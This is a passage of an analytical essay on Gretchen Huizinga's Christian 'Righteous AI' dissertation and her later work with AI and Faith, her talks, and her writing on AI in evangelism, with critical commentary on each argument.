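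Her first case is autonomous weapons. Mark reported that the Vatican wants a total ban, which he thought politically impossible. Huizinga worries that such weapons take the decision to kill away from people and dull their consciences over time. She acknowledges that some Christians outside her study believe armed strength keeps the peace. She allows for both views but wants those who work on weapons to make sure a human always makes the final decision. This requirement is stricter than her reply to Robert Marks's defence of such weapons, and it would rule out the radar-seeking missile he described.

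She is equally wary of machines that make moral decisions. One of her examples is Delphi, a 2021 research system trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements. Huizinga objects that averaging people's opinions gives the wise and the foolish equal weight. More fundamentally, she believes God gave humans a moral responsibility that they cannot delegate. Righteous AI would never be the only judge of anything that requires wisdom, which might end some uses of AI in lending, sentencing and insurance. A court has time to deliberate, so it could follow this rule, but the rule is much harder to apply to a car that must brake before anyone could approve the decision.

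She also argues that data-driven machines inevitably depend on utilitarian ethics, which judges actions by their total benefit. Here she confuses a method of calculation with a moral theory, since developers can forbid a system from taking certain actions however large the benefit.

OpenAI has taken nearly the opposite approach in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the document similar to the previous version in both philosophy and practice.

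OpenAI and Huizinga agree on some things. The company wants models to remain subject to human oversight, and according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the Model Spec's five values is strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves. They disagree about who should decide unforeseen cases. OpenAI's reasoning resembles what some of Huizinga's informants said about people. David said rules can't anticipate every situation, so a person needs the character to respond well. Michael said the Proverbs teach people what kind of person to become. OpenAI hopes for something similar in a machine, but Huizinga thinks only humans have the God-given faculties for it.

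Her rule would exclude many AI agents, which carry out long tasks without asking for approval at every step. But Mowshowitz also criticised many of the new examples in the Model Spec for having obvious answers and failing to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Someone with no religious objection to machine judgement could reasonably share his concern.

### Rightly ordered intelligence and the doubts about AGI

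Huizinga's last application concerns the goal of AI research. She prefers "augmented intelligence", meaning tools that extend human abilities, to machines that replace people. Her preference rests on her idea of *rightly ordered intelligence*, which ranks divine intelligence above human and human above machine. She adapted it from Augustine, who defined virtue as the order of love. A miser who loves gold more than justice is at fault, though there is nothing wrong with the gold. In the same way, AI is good in its proper place. Joan applied the ranking to her own budget and would spend limited research money on improving people's lives and none on superintelligence. Huizinga says she only hinted at the idea in the dissertation and hoped to develop it later.

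Most of the informants doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across all intellectual tasks, would ever exist. John called the idea of a computer making itself cleverer and cleverer "complete nonsense". Timothy compared AI to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, because people had to supply the meaning. Huizinga considered Michael more optimistic about AGI than the others. She wrote that there was no evidence that computers would ever think, understand or create like humans.

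Peter added that God has set limits that people cannot cross, so they needn't be careful about crossing them. Huizinga agreed that Christians shouldn't worry too much if others try. This advice is dangerous because a machine could do enormous harm without crossing any divine limit. Narcisa feared that human sinfulness combined with powerful technology might lead every advanced society to destroy itself.

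The doubts about creativity look less convincing now. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He showed that a grid produces many such pairs and conjectured that no other arrangement does much better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nan Boyi (2026), in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*, reports that the proof combined algebraic number theory with discrete geometry, two distant fields. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on Erdős's problems, stressed that human researchers had taken part. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, reports that the result is correct but raises problems about checking proofs and crediting ideas.

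Although one proof doesn't amount to AGI, it is hard to reconcile with the Magic 8 Ball comparison, because the model's argument had a meaning mathematicians could check, and they hadn't found the argument themselves. The proof also counts against Huizinga's view that AI excels only at recognising patterns in past data.

Other claims in the dissertation don't depend on how well a machine does mathematics. Jonas thought that a neural network could not represent self-giving love, and a machine's proof in geometry is no evidence either way. Moral responsibility is also separate, because it concerns who must answer for a decision, and people can remain answerable for a system cleverer than they are. Wisdom, which Narcisa defined as knowing when to make an exception and ignore the data, is a less clear case. A machine might learn it if it is a skill, and researchers could test whether it had,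 but no test could settle the question if wisdom requires a soul.

The same distinction applies to Huizinga's ranking. She conceded in 2022 that machines already did some tasks better than people, so the ranking is hard to defend as a comparison of abilities. It is easier to defend as a claim about worth and authority, which holds that machines should serve people however capable they become.

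## The AI and Faith fellowship, essays and talks

Huizinga did much of her later work through AI and Faith, a network of clergy, scholars and technologists who want the values of the major religions to influence how companies develop AI. In *AI&F's Evolving Leadership*, board chair David Brenner wrote that the organisation was nearing its fifth anniversary and had more than 100 experts in ten countries. The notice appears to be from 2022, which puts the launch in about 2017. By August 2026, AI and Faith's *Our Experts* listed 223 people, including a Catholic priest, the founder of a Muslim advocacy network, a co-founder of a Buddhist initiative on AI and an editor at *The Economist*.

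According to AI and Faith's *About Us*, research fellows identify the AI issues that matter to religious people, track research on them and connect researchers with each other. Most of the fellows' own research is independent academic work. Contributing fellows edit the newsletter, arrange conference appearances and manage relations with partners, while advisors offer expertise and give talks. The board governs the organisation and creates and fills its staff posts. A research fellowship is therefore a role in a community of experts and doesn't imply a university post or a salary.

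After her doctorate, Huizinga told AI and Faith that it was the most active organisation devoted entirely to bringing "spiritual wisdom" to a largely secular debate, and that she wasn't sure there was another. Christians had already joined that debate in other ways. In April 2019, Christianity Today reported that evangelical leaders had published a statement of AI principles in Washington. Her remark is more plausible if she meant multi-faith organisations.

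### Founding expert, director and fellow

Huizinga said in the same interview that she had been with AI and Faith since 2019, but her member profile gives March 2020. When AI and Faith welcomed her to the board, it already called her a "Founding Expert", a title it gave to about 80 early supporters. Both dates may be right if she received that title in 2019 and joined the board the following spring. The welcome notice credits her with 30 months of podcasting, which would date the notice to around the end of May 2020 if the figure is exact. It also mentions that she had "dived into" developing a digital curriculum for congregations, but doesn't describe her part in it.

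On 5 August, evidently in 2020, the board unanimously chose Huizinga as executive director, the head of staff, according to AI and Faith's *Founding Experts Gretchen Huizinga and Dan Rasmus Named as Executive Director*. The board wanted to turn AI and Faith into a think tank. Rasmus, a consultant who had worked at Microsoft, became director of research. Neither would be paid at first. Huizinga was also preparing a study called Perceptions of AI Ethics, separate from her thesis, as the think tank's first demonstration project.

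Little seems to have come of the appointment. Her later biographies leave it out, and Brenner wrote in 2022 of having been the "de facto executive director" since the organisation started. In 2025 AI and Faith announced someone else as its first executive director. Perhaps Huizinga never really took up the post, or gave it up quickly to finish her doctorate, but the organisation has not explained the discrepancy. The study is also missing from the organisation's current list of projects.

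According to the 2020 announcement, she had earlier founded Extra Strength Media, a non-profit production organisation, and created the Digital Wisdom Project and a Center for Digital Wisdom, which it calls a "nascent consortium". The announcement and King University's *IFC Welcomes Gretchen Huizinga, Host of Microsoft Research Podcast* (2025) both give her first degree as a BA in English.

Huizinga became a research fellow when AI and Faith replaced its single class of experts with several roles, probably in 2021. The organization's *AI&F 3.0 First Wave of almost 50 new Specialized Leaders* names her among the first ten research fellows. Shanen Boettcher was another, and Noreen Herzfeld and Derek Schuurman became advisors. Huizinga interviewed all three for the Beatrice Institute podcast, which therefore drew on the same network as her dissertation.

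It is unclear whether she is still on the board. AI and Faith called her a board member in June 2022, and she has the same title in the author's note to an article she published in October 2025. Evangelical Focus also called her a board member when it reprinted the article in February 2026, but it may have copied the older note. By August 2026 her AI and Faith profile described her only as a research fellow. Brenner's profile mentions chairing the board, so the lack of any board role in hers may mean she has left.

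Her latest known work with colleagues from the organisation is *AI, Ethics, and Trust*, a position paper dated 25 August 2025 that she wrote with Quintin McGrath, John Dyer and Mark Graves. Its subtitle includes the phrase "Biblically-Grounded Christian Position". AI and Faith recommends the paper to evangelical leaders who attended the World Evangelical Alliance (WEA) assembly in *Seoul World Evangelical Alliance (WEA) General Assembly 2025*. McGrath and Dyer were among the 15 speakers AI and Faith listed for its sessions there, but Huizinga was not.

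### AI and Faith under Greg Cootsona

Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian pastor and lecturer in comparative religion at California State University, Chico, became executive director of AI and Faith in 2025. The organization had a staffing grant from the Murdock Trust and considered more than 60 applicants. Cootsona had directed or co-directed grants worth $4.6 million, so the board was hiring a fundraiser as well as a scholar. Princeton Theological Seminary's *Greg Cootsona, MDiv '91, Brings Faith into the AI Conversation* lists responsible use of AI, human dignity and curriculum resources for churches among his goals. Huizinga had worked on curriculum resources for churches five years earlier.

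The organisation now has a project to produce such material with the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funds the project. AI and Faith's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* describes discussion guides, short videos and reading lists for non-denominational churches and mosques. The partners plan to try them out at churches in Southern California and at mosques in the San Francisco Bay Area and around Seattle.

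Huizinga has no visible part in the project. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026), published on 19 March, announces 13 members but names 15, and she is not one of them. Two of her three co-authors are involved: McGrath is on the committee, and the Institute's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI Partners* lists Graves. The project warns against placing "undue hope" in systems people don't fully understand. Her dissertation shares this concern, and her informants called a stronger form of that hope idolatry.

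AI and Faith's *Projects* also includes a plan to write standards for AI products used in Christian ministry, with audits and certificates. The plan deals with a problem that Righteous AI left open, because an auditor can inspect a product but not its makers' faith, and so a certificate can guide a church in a way that the word "righteous" can't. AI and Faith is helping to set up a separate body to do this work, Parapet, named after the biblical command to put a protective barrier on the roof of a new house. Huizinga wanted Christian ideas to improve the technology industry's ethics, but Parapet is also adapting ethical guidance from the IEEE, an engineers' professional body.

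### From machines to the people who make them

Huizinga gave a keynote on Righteous AI at Seattle Pacific University's Erickson Conference in 2023. The university's published abstract follows the dissertation closely, including the claim that humanistic principles are necessary but not sufficient. The university restricts the recording to people with a campus login.

She spoke more openly in Texas that year, when the Lanier Theological Library invited her to join a panel with John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician well known for defending Christianity in public. While she was there, David Capes interviewed her for the library's Stone Chapel Podcast. The library's *Episode 168 Righteous AI with Gretchen Huizinga* credits her with coining "Righteous AI", although two of her informants had used the phrase.

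In 2022 Huizinga said that her next research question was what righteousness would look like in machines. In the transcript of Lanier Theological Library's *Episode 167 Righteous AI*, she instead told Capes that the machine would not be righteous. The people who made and used it would have to be, which made righteousness "an upstream question". The dissertation had already suggested that the better question might be how to make righteous humans. Including users matters because even a well-meaning developer can't control what customers do with a product.

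Huizinga was also blunter about companies than she had been on Microsoft's podcast. She said Microsoft called its effort "responsible AI" and others preferred "ethical" or "trustworthy", or any synonym that would make AI seem "warm and fuzzy". She thought avoiding harm was a good place to start but a low bar. She praised AI that could help a cancer surgeon locate a tumour precisely, but said people can often foresee the damage a technology will do and "want the money more" than they want to prevent it.

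Capes asked whether her approach came down to trusting people, and she said she generally didn't trust them. She said companies want the public's trust because "they don't want to be regulated", and that almost nobody reads an app's terms before accepting them. This was a more suspicious view of the industry than she had shown in 2018, when she asked Ece Kamar how developers could act early enough to make a law unnecessary. Her distrust also makes her proposal harder to rely on. If makers and users are untrustworthy, waiting for them to become righteous is risky, and outside testing or legal penalties, neither of which she proposed in the interview, would protect people in the meantime.

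She argued that ethical conflicts are often excuses, citing an informant who said companies could protect privacy if they were willing to pay for it. She mentioned differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. But the noise makes results less accurate, especially for small groups, so even a hospital with honest staff would have to choose between privacy and accuracy when studying a rare disease.

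Her reading list was unusual for someone discussing AI ethics. Besides Lennox's book *2084*, she recommended the media critics Marshall McLuhan and Neil Postman, who wrote about how technologies such as television change the people who use them. Before the podcast she had spent years studying how digital media affect culture, and she still seemed to see AI partly as a new medium.

Capes also asked Huizinga whether she was optimistic. Huizinga said she had told the panel she feared nothing, because the Holy Spirit was in charge. She did not want to live in the kind of totalitarian society that AI makes easier to run, but said God sometimes does his best work when things go wrong. Her confidence comes from her faith and not from a forecast about the technology, so it gives listeners who don't share that faith no reason to feel reassured. When Capes asked about publishing, Huizinga said she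 had a list of possibilities in her journal but preferred not to say what she thought God was calling her to do.

### The Sojourners essay

Huizinga probably went on to write *AI: Humanity's New Grab for Divine Wisdom*, published by Sojourners. Her authorship is inferred from the wording. The essay repeats the phrase "acceptable rhetorical scaffolding" from her Seattle Pacific abstract, and it calls God the originator, motivator and sustainer of "righteousness", where her dissertation used the same three nouns with "human moral behavior". It dates from the summer of 2023 at the earliest, because it mentions the March 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments and Marc Andreessen's claim that June that AI will save the world.

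The essay presents the dissertation's argument about the "why" and the "how" of being good in a form that fits a magazine. It calls moral behaviour "the fruit, not the root, of a righteous life". Its examples are newer than the dissertation's. Among the critics of AI, it now includes Kate Crawford, whom Huizinga interviewed in 2018, and it notes that Brad Smith of Microsoft had invited religious voices into the conversation.

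The essay suggests that technology leaders called for a pause because they sensed how hard it was to control their own creations. If so, the example supports her case less than she needs. Better motivation would help developers who know what is right and don't do it, but developers who can't predict what their system will do need better methods of testing and control, however righteous they are. A narrower claim, that faith might make them more willing to stop, would be easier to defend.

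Sojourners is a Christian magazine known for its commitment to social justice, and its readers are generally to the left of the evangelical audiences Huizinga more often addresses. So the essay mentions racism in AI development and the theft of creative work, concerns that secular critics share.

### Talks in Tennessee and Virginia, and a fellowship near Oxford

On 7 April 2025 Huizinga gave two free public talks for King University's Institute for Faith and Culture. She gave the first, "To GPT or Not to GPT?", in the university's chapel that morning, and the second, "From Ethical AI to Righteous AI: Can AI be Good?", at a Baptist church in Bristol, Virginia, that evening. King University introduced her as the host of the Microsoft Research Podcast, and the institute's director welcomed her "real-time experience with Microsoft". Her years as an interviewer were evidently still a large part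 of her appeal to Christian hosts.

By October 2025 she had also completed a visiting fellowship at Yarnton Manor, where she continued her research on AI, ethics and theology under Lennox, according to her biography at Evangelical Focus. The manor is in Oxfordshire but belongs to the Lanier Theological Library, which had invited her to Texas, so the fellowship was not at the University of Oxford. The library says it aims to create a Christian community of scholars, students and church leaders there that will "advance the Kingdom of God". She may have held the fellowship in the spring or summer of 2025, since it isn't in King University's March notice.

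### AI and evangelism

Huizinga (2025), in *The Use of AI in Proclamation Evangelism*, turns from the people who build AI to evangelists, who might use it. Proclamation evangelism means announcing the Christian message aloud, often in public. She lists five uses that supporters of AI propose: translating the Bible, producing material suited to local cultures, targeting people's social media feeds, spotting threats to missionaries in hostile countries, and taking over administrative work. She argues that AI may assist a human speaker but must "serve, not supplant". It cannot replace the speaker because evangelism involves testimony about a person's own experience of Jesus, which a machine does not have.

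The essay applies the dissertation's ranking of divine, human and machine intelligence to a particular job, though it doesn't use the phrase "Righteous AI". To the decisions that people had to keep because God made them morally responsible, it adds a kind of speech they have to keep because only a person can be a witness. This argument is stronger than her general appeal to physical presence, because she writes that the command to proclaim the gospel holds "regardless of medium", and a printed Bible or a radio sermon has no body either. But the sermon still carries the words of someone who claims to believe them. A chatbot that described its own conversion would be giving false testimony, even if its doctrine was correct.

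Huizinga spends less time on what could go wrong with the five uses. Many of the languages that still lack a Bible have little written text for a model to learn from, so translation in seconds may be least reliable where missionaries need it most. Targeting social media feeds means using the same data and algorithms that the dissertation criticised for fuelling outrage. Huizinga doesn't say whether a good message justifies this method, though a believer might think it does.

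The essay appeared in *Lausanne Global Analysis*, a publication of the Lausanne Movement, an international evangelical network. *AI and the Great Commission* (Niermann and McGrath, 2025) introduced the issue as a way to help church leaders understand their times. McGrath had written the position paper with Huizinga two months earlier. Evangelical Focus reprinted the essay in 2026 as *The use of AI in proclamation evangelism*.

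*Evangelicals consider AI's role in the Great Commission*, an article on another news site, Christian Today, quotes several passages of the essay word for word but attributes them to Lausanne and its "authors" rather than to Huizinga. It combines them with a separate Lausanne briefing, which says that people can never assign moral agency to machines. Huizinga would agree with that, but the article makes it hard for readers to tell her essay from the movement's own guidance.

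All these hosts and publishers are Christian, although Huizinga set out to add a missing voice to a secular debate. She told AI and Faith in 2022 that non-believers had found her work intriguing, but she gave no examples. A search found no responses to her ideas from outside Christian circles, though it may have missed some. Her doctoral committee at a public university, which included the computer scientist Edward Lazowska, approved her thesis. This is the nearest thing to an outside assessment, though the committee's members didn't necessarily agree with her.
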